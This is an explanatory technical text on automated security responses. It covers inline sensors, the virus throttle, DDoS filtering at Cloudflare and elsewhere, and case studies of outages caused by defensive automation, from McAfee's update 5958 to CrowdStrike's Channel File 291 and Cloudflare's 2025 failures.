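An inline sensor can also interrupt the whole network. Inspection delays each packet, by 50 microseconds in an example from Scarfone and Mell. The delay grows under heavy load, and an overloaded inline sensor may drop packets whether or not they are part of an attack. An overloaded passive sensor would only miss some attacks. Scarfone and Mell advise choosing inline sensors that recognize overload and then either forward some traffic with little or no inspection, which amounts to failing open for that traffic, or discard low-priority traffic, which amounts to failing closed.

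Many inline devices guard against complete failure with a bypass switch that joins the incoming and outgoing cables when the power goes off. Suppose an office's only internet connection runs through one sensor. If the sensor fails closed, email, payments and internet calls stop for everyone until somebody reconnects the cables. If it fails open, the firewall and endpoint agents still work, and the office loses only its protection against attacks that the sensor alone would have stopped, which is usually the smaller loss in an ordinary hour.

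A sensor that fails open lets traffic through uninspected, and attackers can crash it on purpose with floods of traffic or strangely fragmented packets. Failing closed, which blocks all traffic, makes more sense in front of a system that few people use but that would be very damaging to lose, such as a backup server. Organizations can make both outcomes less likely by installing a second sensor that takes over when the first fails, though it may have no record of the connections already open or of how many failed logins the first had counted.

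### Delaying connections with the virus throttle

Some responses interfere less than dropping a connection. A sensor can remove an infected attachment and deliver the rest of the email, or limit how much of the network's capacity one protocol may use. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed slowing worms by limiting only the rate of connections to new machines. A worm makes an infected machine contact as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, whereas a healthy machine makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently.

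*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of up to five addresses the computer has recently contacted. Connections to those addresses go through immediately, as does a connection to a new address if the list has room. Any other connection joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue, along with any others to the same address, and puts that address on the list in place of the oldest one. If the queue reaches 100 packets, the throttle treats the machine as infected and refuses all further connections.

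A worm that tries r new addresses a second adds r packets to the queue each second while the throttle removes about one, so the queue should fill in roughly 100/(r − 1) seconds. For an artificial worm that made 20 attempts a second, the formula predicts 5.3 seconds. The measured average was 5.44 seconds, during which five connections got out. The throttle stopped Nimda in 0.25 seconds, after one connection. The formula predicts about 0.8 seconds at Nimda's measured rate of 120 attempts a second, so Nimda filled the queue faster than a steady stream would have, perhaps because it sent its packets in bursts. A version of the throttle for UDP stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any connections got out.

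The throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine but not from entering it, so its value depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 Windows machines and repeated each experiment ten times. With no throttles, the worm infected all 16 in a little over 20 minutes on average. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three quarters, it infected only about half the machines in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it did not spread at all. The worm's traffic fell more steadily as more machines had throttles, by about a quarter when a quarter of them did and by about 90% when three quarters did. Since much of the harm from worms comes from congestion, even partial installation would have helped.

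Researchers who ran the throttle on their own computers reported no problems. Twycross and Williamson also recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's internal network and ran it through a simulated throttle, which let most of it pass without delay and never flagged it as a worm. They described these results as preliminary, and network use has changed since then. Many web pages now load material from 30 unfamiliar servers, and a throttle that released one new connection a second would take about half a minute to let such a page finish loading.

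The throttle only delays connections at first, but it cuts off a machine's network access once the queue is full. An inventory tool that contacted 300 machines at 20 a second would lose access after about five seconds, as the artificial worm did, so an administrator would have to exempt it or run it more slowly. Attackers can also slow down to avoid the cutoff. A worm that contacts one new machine a second never fills the queue and can still try 3,600 machines in an hour. That is much slower than Slammer and gives people some time to respond, but the throttle would not slow a human intruder who moves to another machine every half hour.

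### Industrial control networks

Even a brief delay can matter when the traffic controls machinery. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (SP 800-82 Rev. 3, 2023) covers factory controllers and other computers that run physical processes. NIST warns that isolating a system under attack may harm the process, and may be impossible without affecting performance or safety. Possible responses range from doing nothing to shutting everything down, and NIST recommends choosing among them through a risk assessment focused on the incident.

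An inline sensor can create the same problem by dropping a single packet. Suppose pressure is rising in a tank and an operator sends a command to open a relief valve. If a rule treats that command as suspicious, the sensor drops it and the valve stays shut. Emergency commands are especially likely to look abnormal because operators almost never send them. The operator may have only seconds to find another way to open the valve, whereas a shopper whose web request is dropped can reload the page.

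A sensor that acts in microseconds leaves no time to assess risk, so engineers have to assess the risk of each blocking rule in advance. They also have few opportunities to correct their choices. NIST notes that many changes to industrial systems can happen only during scheduled maintenance, and installing an inline sensor usually requires a short network outage. It is often safer to use passive sensors inside the plant and block traffic only at the boundary with the office network. A mistake there may stop production reports from reaching the office, but the operators can still control the plant.

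### How narrow signature blocking is

The four questions have different answers for dropping a connection, blocking an address and throttling a machine.

| | Evidence | Action | Reach | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a connection | Traffic matches a written rule | Discards that connection | Everyone whose traffic matches | Each drop ends with the connection, but the rule stays until an administrator changes it |
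| Blocking an address | Earlier traffic from the address matched a rule | Discards everything from the address | Everyone who shares the address | A timer expires |
| Virus throttle | Many connections to new addresses in a short time | Delays them, then refuses all connections | One machine | Delays end as the queue empties; the refusal has no timer |

Each drop relies on narrow evidence and affects one connection, but a single rule can drop any number of connections. A rule that matches one rare worm affects almost nobody, while a careless rule on the same sensor can stop every customer from logging in. An hourly cap on drops is a poor remedy because, like a cap on isolations, it would be reached during an outbreak, when drops are most needed. The harm from a bad rule therefore continues until someone traces the complaints to the sensor, which can take a while if the people complaining know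 only that a page won't load.

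## Filtering denial-of-service floods

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle until it stops working. An inline sensor at the target is little help, because the flood fills the connection in front of it. If a flood of ten gigabits per second is sent to a company with a one-gigabit connection, the provider's router at the other end of the cable has to drop about nine packets in ten, including most of the company's legitimate traffic. Even a sensor that recognized every attack packet could not recover the lost legitimate packets. The internet provider, or a specialist company with much larger connections, has to remove the flood further upstream.

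One such company is Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and other networks and publishes much of what outsiders know about this kind of defense. Network-layer attacks flood a target with packets, while HTTP attacks flood it with web requests. Cloudflare (2026) reports that about 97% of the network-layer attacks it stopped in the first half of 2026 stayed below 500 megabits per second. Attacks of that size are small by the company's standards, but 100 megabits per second is enough to overwhelm a single server.

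The largest floods have grown quickly. In *How Cloudflare auto-mitigated world record 3.8 Tbps DDoS attack*, Arora, Bohrer and colleagues describe a then-record flood of 3.8 terabits (trillion bits) per second. The record reached 7.3 Tbps in May 2025 and 29.7 Tbps in the third quarter of that year, according to *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025). The 29.7 Tbps flood came from Aisuru, a network of one to four million infected machines. Aisuru's traffic also disrupted American internet providers that carried it but were not its targets.

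### Blackholing, Flowspec and scrubbing

The crudest response, blackholing, discards every packet addressed to the victim. The provider's routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes, which tell each router where to send traffic for a given address. To blackhole an address, the provider announces a route for it that leads nowhere, and the routers drop traffic to that address at the edge of the network.

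Blackholing makes the victim unreachable, which is what the attacker wanted, but it can still make sense for the provider. If 500 customers share a connection and a flood aimed at one of them fills it, blackholing that customer's address restores service to the other 499. The victim was already offline, so it loses little more while the flood lasts. However, the blackhole keeps the victim offline after the flood ends, until someone removes it or a timer runs out. With a one-hour timer, an attacker could keep a website offline for an hour by flooding it for one minute.

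Flowspec, an extension to BGP, lets the provider discard only some of the victim's traffic. An operator or a program writes a rule once, and BGP carries it to every participating router within moments. The rule can select packets by address, protocol, port, length and a few other features. The routers can drop the matching packets, limit their rate or send them elsewhere.

A Flowspec rule works well against some reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends requests to other people's servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers reply to the victim. Older time servers, for example, answer a short request with a long list of recent connections. A rule that drops packets from UDP port 123, which the time service uses, blocks these replies. Yoachimik (2025) warns in *Defending the Internet* that a rule that is too broad also stops the victim's computers from setting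 their clocks. Attackers have also used the "Quote of the Day" service on UDP port 17 for reflection, and blocking that port is harmless because no modern application uses it.

Limiting the rate of matching packets can block almost as much legitimate traffic as dropping them all, because a router cannot tell good packets from bad ones that match the same rule. If a rule matches 40 gigabits per second of attack traffic and 0.4 gigabits per second of legitimate traffic, and limits the total to one gigabit per second, only about 2.5% of each gets through. The limit mainly protects the connection for traffic that the rule doesn't match.

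Scrubbing is more precise. The provider diverts the victim's traffic to a scrubbing center, where dedicated machines remove the flood and forward the rest. Nokia's *BGP FlowSpec for IPv4 and IPv6* describes a network in which a router has two connections to such a center, one of which Nokia calls the "dirty" interface. The machines can run checks that a simple router rule cannot, such as whether a packet belongs to a connection that both sides opened. But the detour adds delay, and a person or a program has to start it when an attack begins and end it afterward.

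Cloudflare avoids the switch by keeping its filters in the path all the time. Many of its data centers announce the same customer address, an arrangement called anycast, so each packet goes to a data center near its sender. A flood from all over the world therefore splits up before it reaches any filter. 477 data centers each handled part of the 7.3 Tbps attack.

### How dosd builds a filter

Every Cloudflare server runs a program called dosd, short for "denial-of-service daemon", which can detect a flood and start dropping it without input from a person or a central system. Yoachimik describes how dosd responded to a 7.3 Tbps attack that delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds to one address belonging to a hosting provider.

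When a packet reaches a server, a small program in the kernel, the core of the operating system, applies any active filters. It also copies a sample of packets to dosd. Because dosd analyzes copies, it doesn't delay the traffic.

dosd looks for features that many sampled packets share, such as an unusual length, and for features that normal packets lack. It combines these features in different ways to produce candidate fingerprints, each of which could serve as a filter.

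dosd counts how many sampled packets match each candidate and ranks the one with the most matches first. It takes no action while that count is below a set threshold, because the matches could come from ordinary traffic.

Once the count passes the threshold, dosd compiles the fingerprint into an eBPF program, a short piece of code that the kernel can run on each arriving packet. From then on, the kernel drops matching packets before the rest of the system processes them.

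**Sharing.** The server sends its best fingerprints to other servers in the same data center and around the world, which Cloudflare calls gossiping.

**Expiry.** When no more traffic matches the filter, it times out and the server removes it.

Cloudflare takes an average of up to three seconds to detect a network-layer attack and start blocking it, according to its *How DDoS protection works*. At the average rate of the 7.3 Tbps attack, about 2.5 terabytes would arrive in that time. Cloudflare can absorb that much traffic across its data centers, but an ordinary company could not.

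Choosing among the candidates is the hardest step. Suppose a server samples 1,000 packets addressed to the victim, of which 900 belong to the flood and 100 are legitimate. These invented figures show how three candidates might perform:

| Fingerprint | Flood packets matched | Legitimate packets matched |
|---|---|---|
| Any UDP packet to this address | 900 | 60 |
| UDP packets exactly 1,028 bytes long | 890 | 3 |
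| The same, from one particular sender | 1 | 0 |

The middle candidate is clearly the best filter, but dosd can't distinguish legitimate packets from attack packets and has only the total matches for each candidate: 960, 893 and 1. Choosing the highest total would always favor the broadest candidate, because adding a condition can never increase the number of matches. dosd must have some other way of favoring specific fingerprints, perhaps by comparing the traffic with what is normal for that address. Yoachimik writes that dosd looks for the most accurate fingerprint and uses "other proprietary techniques", but doesn't explain how it weighs blocking a few more attack packets against blocking a few more customers.

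The last row of the table shows why dosd leaves the sender's address out of the fingerprint when an attack comes from many places. The 7.3 Tbps flood came from more than 122,000 addresses, each sending on average less than a thousandth of one percent of the traffic, so filtering any one of them would have removed almost nothing. In an attack from three rented servers, the sender's address would identify the attack traffic very well. Cloudflare's software estimates how informative each feature is for the attack in progress and builds the fingerprint accordingly.

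Leaving the source address out of the fingerprint also avoids blocking people just because they share an address with an infected device, such as a camera in their home, or because the attacker has forged their address. However, the filter drops matching packets from anyone, including a customer whose software produces packets of the same length as the attacker's.

Attackers can make filtering harder by varying every packet feature they control. The 7.3 Tbps flood hit an average of about 22,000 ports on its target, so the destination port was also a poor way to identify attack packets. Aisuru's 29.7 Tbps attack randomized other packet features as well, though Yoachimik and Pacheco report that Cloudflare's systems still stopped it without human help. If attack packets shared only their destination and their use of UDP, the only matching filter would drop all UDP traffic to the victim. This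 would hardly affect a plain website, but it would be close to blackholing for a company that hosts voice calls or online games.

Cloudflare acknowledges that its systems can interpret common protocols but lack the information to judge traffic in a customer's own UDP protocol. Its Programmable Flow Protection tool therefore lets customers write their own filters for that traffic. Customers know what their traffic should look like, but they have to decide how to filter it before an attack.

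### Local and central detection

Because each server acts alone, dosd can miss an attack spread thinly across many data centers. If 477 data centers each receive an extra 20 megabits per second, the increase may not look unusual at any of them, but the victim receives more than nine gigabits per second. Cloudflare's *Main components* describes a global version of dosd that collects samples from every data center and automatically sends out instructions when the total looks like an attack. The global version also monitors the health of customers' web servers and can respond when it starts to deteriorate.

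Most detection is local, however. *A deep-dive into Cloudflare's autonomous edge DDoS protection*, an older description by Yoachimik, reports that dosd had detected 98.6% of network-layer attacks over the previous few months. Because dosd sampled packets 81 times as fast as the central system of the time, it could find small attacks that the central system would miss.

### Confidence and the choice of action

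For web traffic, Cloudflare's software can block a request, record it and let it through, limit the rate of such requests, or present a challenge, which is a test that the visitor or their browser must pass. Each detection rule has a default action that depends on how confident Cloudflare is that matching traffic belongs to an attack.

Wrongly challenging a legitimate user does less harm than wrongly blocking one, so the action threshold can be lower. For example, if a challenge stops an attacker as well as a block would but does a tenth of the harm to a legitimate shopper, a threshold of 50% falls to about 9%. These figures are hypothetical and assume that a person is there to respond. A payment processor's server that automatically confirms orders cannot solve a puzzle, so challenging it does as much harm as blocking it.

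Customers can correct some mistakes themselves. Cloudflare advises a customer whose legitimate traffic triggers a rule to lower the rule's sensitivity. The customer can first set the rule to record matches without blocking, then lower the sensitivity until the legitimate traffic no longer matches. The drawback, as with the simulation mode of an intrusion prevention system, is that the rule stops nothing during the test.

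### Why Cloudflare leaves people out

A 31.4 Tbps flood in late 2025 lasted 35 seconds. According to Cloudflare's report for the first half of 2026, 90.6% of network-layer attacks ended within ten minutes. Cloudflare concludes that people have no practical chance to intervene, because the attack is over by the time an analyst reads the alarm. Even a short flood can cause failed connections and inconsistent data that take a company hours or days to sort out.

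These figures come from a company that sells automatic protection, and they cover only attacks it stopped. Some attackers may have given up early because their floods had no effect, in which case floods against an unprotected target could last longer. Ten minutes is also enough for an engineer already watching the network to install a filter, though the service would be down in the meantime.

The number of attacks is a stronger reason for automation than their duration. Cloudflare counted about 5,300 network-layer attacks an hour. If an analyst took one minute to approve each response, the company would need about 89 analysts on duty at all hours, and most of their decisions would still come late. Manual work is also prone to mistakes. In *Post Mortem*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, describes an early outage that occurred partly because staff misapplied a rate limit after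 fighting a flood through the night.

It is much less clear how often the automatic filters block legitimate traffic. Yoachimik reports that the 7.3 Tbps defense triggered no alerts and caused no incidents, but doesn't say how many legitimate packets were dropped. The absence of incidents is weak evidence that few were, because users whose connections fail will rarely trace the failure to a filter on someone else's network. A convincing measurement would compare what legitimate users sent with what the protected server received.

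Wrongly blocking some legitimate traffic does little harm during a flood that would otherwise take the service down. A filter that lets 97% of legitimate traffic through is then a large improvement, and the users behind the other 3% are no worse off. Filtering does more harm when there is no attack. When tickets for a popular concert go on sale, for example, a website may receive a hundred times its usual traffic from people all over a country using the same app, and their requests will look very much alike. If a filter mistakes these requests for a flood and drops them, the site loses sales it would otherwise have made.

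### The Cloudflare router crash of March 2013

The worst known failures of flood defenses have come more from the systems that distribute rules and redirect traffic than from badly aimed filters. Years before dosd, Cloudflare used Flowspec to send rules to its routers. In March 2013, an attacker flooded the name servers of a Cloudflare customer, which translate web addresses into internet addresses. Prince recounts in *Today's Outage Post Mortem* that an internal tool analyzed the flood and reported that its packets were between 99,971 and 99,985 bytes long.

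The tool had reported an impossible packet length. Cloudflare's network accepted packets of at most 4,470 bytes. Jonathan (2013) pointed out in *Cloudflare offline*, a post to an Australian network operators' mailing list, that the length field of an ordinary internet packet cannot hold a value above 65,535. A member of the operations team nevertheless turned the tool's output into a rule, as was normal practice, and Flowspec relayed it to the company's routers. The rule should have matched no packets, but the routers ran out of memory trying to process it and crashed.

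All 23 of Cloudflare's data centers went offline, along with about 785,000 websites by Bitdefender's count. Some routers restarted automatically, but the few data centers that came back then received the whole network's traffic and failed again. Other routers were stuck, so Cloudflare had to phone data centers and ask staff to restart them by hand. Full service returned after 62 minutes.

Software produced the absurd measurement, spread the rule and crashed, but a person approved the rule, so the incident falls outside automated response as defined here. It also does little to support requiring approval first, because an operator under pressure accepted a number that a one-line check against the maximum packet size would have rejected.

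The rule was also narrow, covering one address, one port and a range of 15 packet lengths. It did harm because it reached every router at once. Prince wrote that Cloudflare would look into sending rules only to the data centers that needed them. The company later stopped using Flowspec, but fast distribution has remained a hazard, as its outages in November and December 2025 showed.

### The CenturyLink outage of August 2020

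On 30 August 2020, a Flowspec rule disabled much of CenturyLink, one of the world's largest internet carriers, for about five hours. A customer had asked CenturyLink to block traffic from a single address. According to *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis* (Medina and Kesavan, 2020), the company accidentally used wildcards, which match any value, instead of that address in the rule.

BTW Media, drawing on a customer's copy of CenturyLink's outage report, attributes the error to the software. In this account, a fault between the operators' interface and the network equipment turned the requested address into a wildcard. The interface should have rejected wildcards, and a second filter should have rejected any rule that covered several addresses, but that filter treated the wildcard as one address. If this is right, the operator's request was reasonable, and a second person checking it would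 have found nothing wrong because the error arose later.

The resulting rule interfered with BGP, the protocol that carried it. Prince offered a likely explanation for what followed (*August 30th 2020*, 2020), but stressed that it was speculation. A router would connect to its neighbors, work through a long list of updates, reach the bad rule and start blocking BGP, which would drop its connections. Because Flowspec rules last only as long as the connection that delivered them, the rule would then disappear, and the router would reconnect and repeat the cycle. Medina and Kesavan describe the same loop, and BGP updates across the internet did rise from about 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26. Removing a rule when its source disconnects is normally a sensible precaution, but here it would have kept the failure going.

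CenturyLink's engineers took about four hours to identify the rule. They blocked it across the network at 14:14 UTC, and service was stable by 15:10. Meanwhile, customers had trouble moving their traffic to other carriers because CenturyLink's routers kept advertising routes that the customers had withdrawn. In *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, Bush (2020) thought these stuck routes did more damage than the original fault.

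Automation also limited the harm. Within eight minutes, Cloudflare's software had stopped using CenturyLink in 48 cities and moved traffic to other carriers after checking that they had room for it. Connection errors soon fell to about a quarter of their peak, and manual work by Cloudflare's staff reduced them by only another 5%. The software could not help websites whose only connection ran through CenturyLink.

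CenturyLink switched off its Flowspec system while it tested a repair and changed the second filter to reject wildcards. The filter change would stop this error. A check that worked out which packets the finished rule would match, and refused any rule that matched BGP traffic, would also stop other errors that produce such rules.

### The Azure outage of July 2024

On 30 July 2024, users around the world had trouble reaching services on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers* mentions disruptions ranging from stalled Outlook email to problems with orders in the Starbucks app. The first explanation was an unexpected spike in usage. In a later statement quoted by The Stack, Microsoft acknowledged that a DDoS attack had activated its defenses and that initial investigations suggested an error in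 those defenses had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it".

Microsoft's preliminary review, which the software company Workspot reproduced for its customers in *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), gives a different account. The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC and was a SYN flood, in which the sender requests connections but never completes them. Microsoft's software stopped it automatically, with minimal effect on customers. The outage began at 11:45, an hour after the attack ended, while the protection was automatically switching off.

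During an attack, Microsoft's network routes traffic through its DDoS protection service, and afterward the traffic should return to its usual path. A power failure had cut off the control system from one site in Europe, so the routes there could not change back, and European traffic kept passing through the protection service. That alone would have been harmless, but an older configuration error, unrelated to the attack, also sent traffic from outside Europe through the service. The combined load caused congestion, and connections slowed or failed in several regions.

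Microsoft's monitoring detected the problem within two minutes, but people took much longer to find and correct the cause. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), engineers traced the problem to one European site after 25 minutes, confirmed congestion after 70 minutes and had rerouted most of the traffic by 13:58. Some connections continued to fail. At 16:15 the engineers found a device still attracting traffic after the control system had sent it a command to stop. It didn't respond to repeated commands, so they removed it from the network, and service returned to normal at 19:43.

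In this incident, the software recognized the attack correctly and no operator chose a wrong filter. The automated response failed only when it had to end the diversion. A dosd filter times out automatically when matching traffic stops, but ending a diversion requires new routes, which depend on a working control system. Microsoft added the missing configuration and planned better monitoring for cases where a protection service still carries traffic but no longer receives commands.

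## Antivirus quarantine and the updates that disabled protected machines

Antivirus software normally locks away one suspect file on one computer, a much smaller action than diverting a network's traffic. When a program tries to open or run a file, the antivirus software compares the file with its definitions, which are signatures for malicious files and instructions for dealing with them. If a definition matches, the software denies the program access to the file. It may try to remove the malicious part. Otherwise it moves the file to a protected folder, usually in scrambled form, and records its original location. An administrator who decides that the alarm was false can put the file back.

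Antivirus quarantine acts on specific evidence, affects a single file, and can be reversed with one command. But the same quarantine can happen on every customer's machines, because the vendor sends all customers the same definitions and most products install them without asking for approval.

When an antivirus definition wrongly matches a Windows file, the error repeats on every computer with an identical copy, whereas if it wrongly matches a personal photo, one person temporarily loses that photo. Axelsson's arithmetic counts false alarms as a small share of many different events, but here a single false alarm repeats millions of times. An hourly cap on quarantines per computer would not help, since each computer quarantines only one file. The vendor would have to count quarantines across all its customers and step in when the same file kept appearing.

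### McAfee's update 5958

The security company McAfee released definition update 5958 at 13:00 UTC on 21 April 2010, according to a company statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2010). One of its definitions was meant to find the virus W32/Wecorl.a. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, US-CERT, warned that on Windows XP with Service Pack 3 the definition also matched svchost.exe. Windows uses this legitimate program to run many background services, including some that the network connection needs.

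McAfee's software blocked and quarantined svchost.exe. The machine then shut down with an error or, in some cases, crashed, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*. After that, many machines restarted repeatedly or came back without a network connection.

Large organizations used a central McAfee tool, ePolicy Orchestrator, to send definitions to all their computers. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, the tool seems to have spread the bad update faster but could not undo it, because the affected machines had lost their network connections. McAfee soon published a corrected update, 5959, and a small extra file that suppressed the false alarm. It also released a repair tool that restored svchost.exe, and it warned customers not to restart an affected computer before following the repair steps, according to 6abc's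 *McAfee issues manual fix*. Someone had to bring the repair to each machine that was already offline.

Quarantine can be reversed only if the computer still works well enough for someone to restore the file. McAfee's software kept svchost.exe intact, but Windows needed the file in place to run normally and receive the correction. The software could have prevented this by comparing each system file with a list of fingerprints of genuine Windows files before quarantining it, and asking for approval if the file was an exact copy. This check would still catch a virus that had altered or replaced the file.

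### The Defender rule that deleted shortcuts

Microsoft made a similar mistake with its own security software in January 2023. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint includes attack surface reduction rules, which block behavior that malware often relies on, even when no known malicious file is present. One rule stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly. An update on 13 January changed the rule's detection logic so that it also matched harmless files, mostly the shortcuts behind the icons in the Start menu and on the taskbar.

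Defender deleted the matching files, according to Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023). The programs remained on the computer, but the icons users clicked to open them were gone. The trouble began at 08:51 UTC, according to a Microsoft notice that the email-security company AppRiver relayed to its customers. Microsoft corrected the rule in a later update but told customers that the update would not restore the deleted shortcuts. It published scripts to recreate them the next day. Some users found the scripts troublesome and wrote their own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update*.

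The rule did no harm on computers where administrators had set it only to record matches. This supports the usual advice to try a rule in that mode before letting it block, but a trial covers only the version tested. An administrator could have tested this rule for months, found no false positives, switched on blocking, and still had computers harmed when Microsoft changed the rule's logic overnight.

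In spring 2026, a Defender update mistakenly labeled two root certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate issuer, a severe threat and quarantined them. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. According to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), a later definition update restored them automatically. The 2023 correction, by contrast, left the shortcuts missing.

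### CrowdStrike's Channel File 291

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's endpoint agent crashed Windows computers around the world without identifying anything as malicious. The agent, called the Falcon sensor, runs program code that changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version. CrowdStrike can also send it data files at any time, called channel files, that describe suspicious behavior.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between a detection template and the sensor's code. In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's engineers fill in a criterion for each field in a template, and the sensor compares these criteria with activity on the computer. This template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only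 20 values to compare with them.

The mismatch had no effect for almost five months because the last field in the form always contained a wildcard, so the sensor did not look up the 21st value. CrowdStrike used a wildcard there in all 12 of its automated test cases and in the four sets of criteria it sent to customers in March and April.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more sets of criteria in a new version of Channel File 291, and one of them had a specific criterion in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator passed the file before release because it relied on the template's definition, which specified 21 values. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to read the 21st entry in a list of 20. It read memory past the end of the list and used the contents as the address of the value, but that address was invalid.

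When an ordinary program tries to use an invalid address, only that program crashes. But the CrowdStrike code ran in the kernel, where the same error makes Windows stop the whole computer. The sensor also loads early during startup, to catch malware that starts early too, so many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them were used by airlines, hospitals and other critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but did little for those already crashing, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them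 by hand. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the usual number of CrowdStrike sensors were back online.

CrowdStrike tried new versions of the sensor on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, before offering them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Channel files skipped these steps because CrowdStrike classed them as data rather than code. A hospital that had chosen to keep an older version of the sensor would still have received Channel File 291, and its computers would have crashed if that version was 7.11 or later.

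### Cloudflare's oversized bot file

A data file also caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019. The company uses a machine-learning model to score each web request by how likely it is to come from a bot (an automated program) rather than a person, and customers can block requests with suspicious scores. The file lists which inputs, called features, the model should use. A database query rebuilds it every five minutes, and Cloudflare distributes each new version to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

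Cloudflare (2025) describes how the file went wrong on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions to show users some tables that had previously been hidden from them. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table with a certain name but didn't specify which database to look in. After the change, it found the columns in a second database as well and listed them again. The file normally contained about 60 features and now contained more than 200. (Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would have brought it only to about 120, so its figures don't quite fit together.)

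The software on each server set aside memory for at most 200 features and, unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, checked that limit. But its programmers had provided no way to continue if the file was too large, so the software stopped with an error, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare was introducing the permissions change gradually, which is normally a sensible precaution but made this fault harder to find. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part of the database, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. As a result, the network repeatedly failed and recovered. Engineers suspected a DDoS attack, perhaps from the Aisuru botnet. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, happened to go down at the same time.

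The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Engineers stopped the distribution of new files at 14:24, and by 14:30 they had replaced the bad file with an older one, which restored most traffic. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which had also failed.

An older version of Cloudflare's software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so any customer with a rule to block bots would have blocked large numbers of people too. These faulty scores did cause an automated response to go wrong, even though the rule itself worked as intended.

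### The urgent change of December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its web application firewall checked up to 128 kilobytes of each web request for attacks. To catch more attacks on the vulnerability, engineers began gradually raising this limit to one megabyte.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. The engineers turned the tool off because nobody needed it at that moment and it didn't affect customers' traffic. They used a separate configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

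The switch was meant for disabling rules that cause problems, and Cloudflare followed its normal procedure in using it. But the company had never used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The older version of its software skipped the rule correctly, then looked for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, and a bug that had been in the code for years made the software return an error instead of the web page.

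The outage began at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident within three minutes, and it fixed the problem after 25 minutes. Cloudflare was acting quickly because of the React vulnerability, but the change that caused the outage, turning off an unused test tool, could have waited. Making that change on a few servers first would hardly have delayed anyone's protection.

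### Releasing updates in stages

Both companies chose staged release as their main remedy. The vendor sends an update to a small "canary group" of machines, waits to see if problems appear, and then sends it to successively larger groups. If CrowdStrike had first sent Channel File 291 to 1% of the machines it eventually affected, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, which would still have been a serious incident.

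The first group to receive an update has to include the kinds of machine it might break. A trial of McAfee's update 5958 on newer versions of Windows would have found nothing wrong. The vendor also needs to notice when machines stop reporting, since a computer that crashes on startup cannot send an error report. Staging does little about faults that take longer to appear than the vendor will wait, such as a false positive on a program that a company runs only at the end of the month.

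Validation and safe fallback deal with a bad file after it arrives. CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. When such a check fails, Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last file that worked, which the company calls failing stale. If no earlier file is available, it fails open or closed depending on the service. The bot model fails open because an hour without bot scores harms most websites less than an hour offline.

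The table shows which of these remedies, along with moving security software out of the kernel, would probably have helped in each case.

| Failure | Staged release | Checks and a safe fallback | Running outside the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | Yes, if the early group included the affected version of Windows | No, the file was valid but wrong | No |
| Defender, 2023 | Yes | No, for the same reason | No |
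| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |

A format check cannot catch a well-formed definition that identifies the wrong file. To catch that before release, the vendor has to run the definition against a large collection of legitimate files, including those from every supported version of Windows.

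In August 2024, CrowdStrike reported that it had begun releasing channel files in stages and testing every new set of criteria. Customers could also choose where and when to install these files. This control is valuable to a hospital, which might want an update to run elsewhere for a few hours first. Waiting is less useful if every customer does it, because they rely on others installing the update first to reveal any problems.

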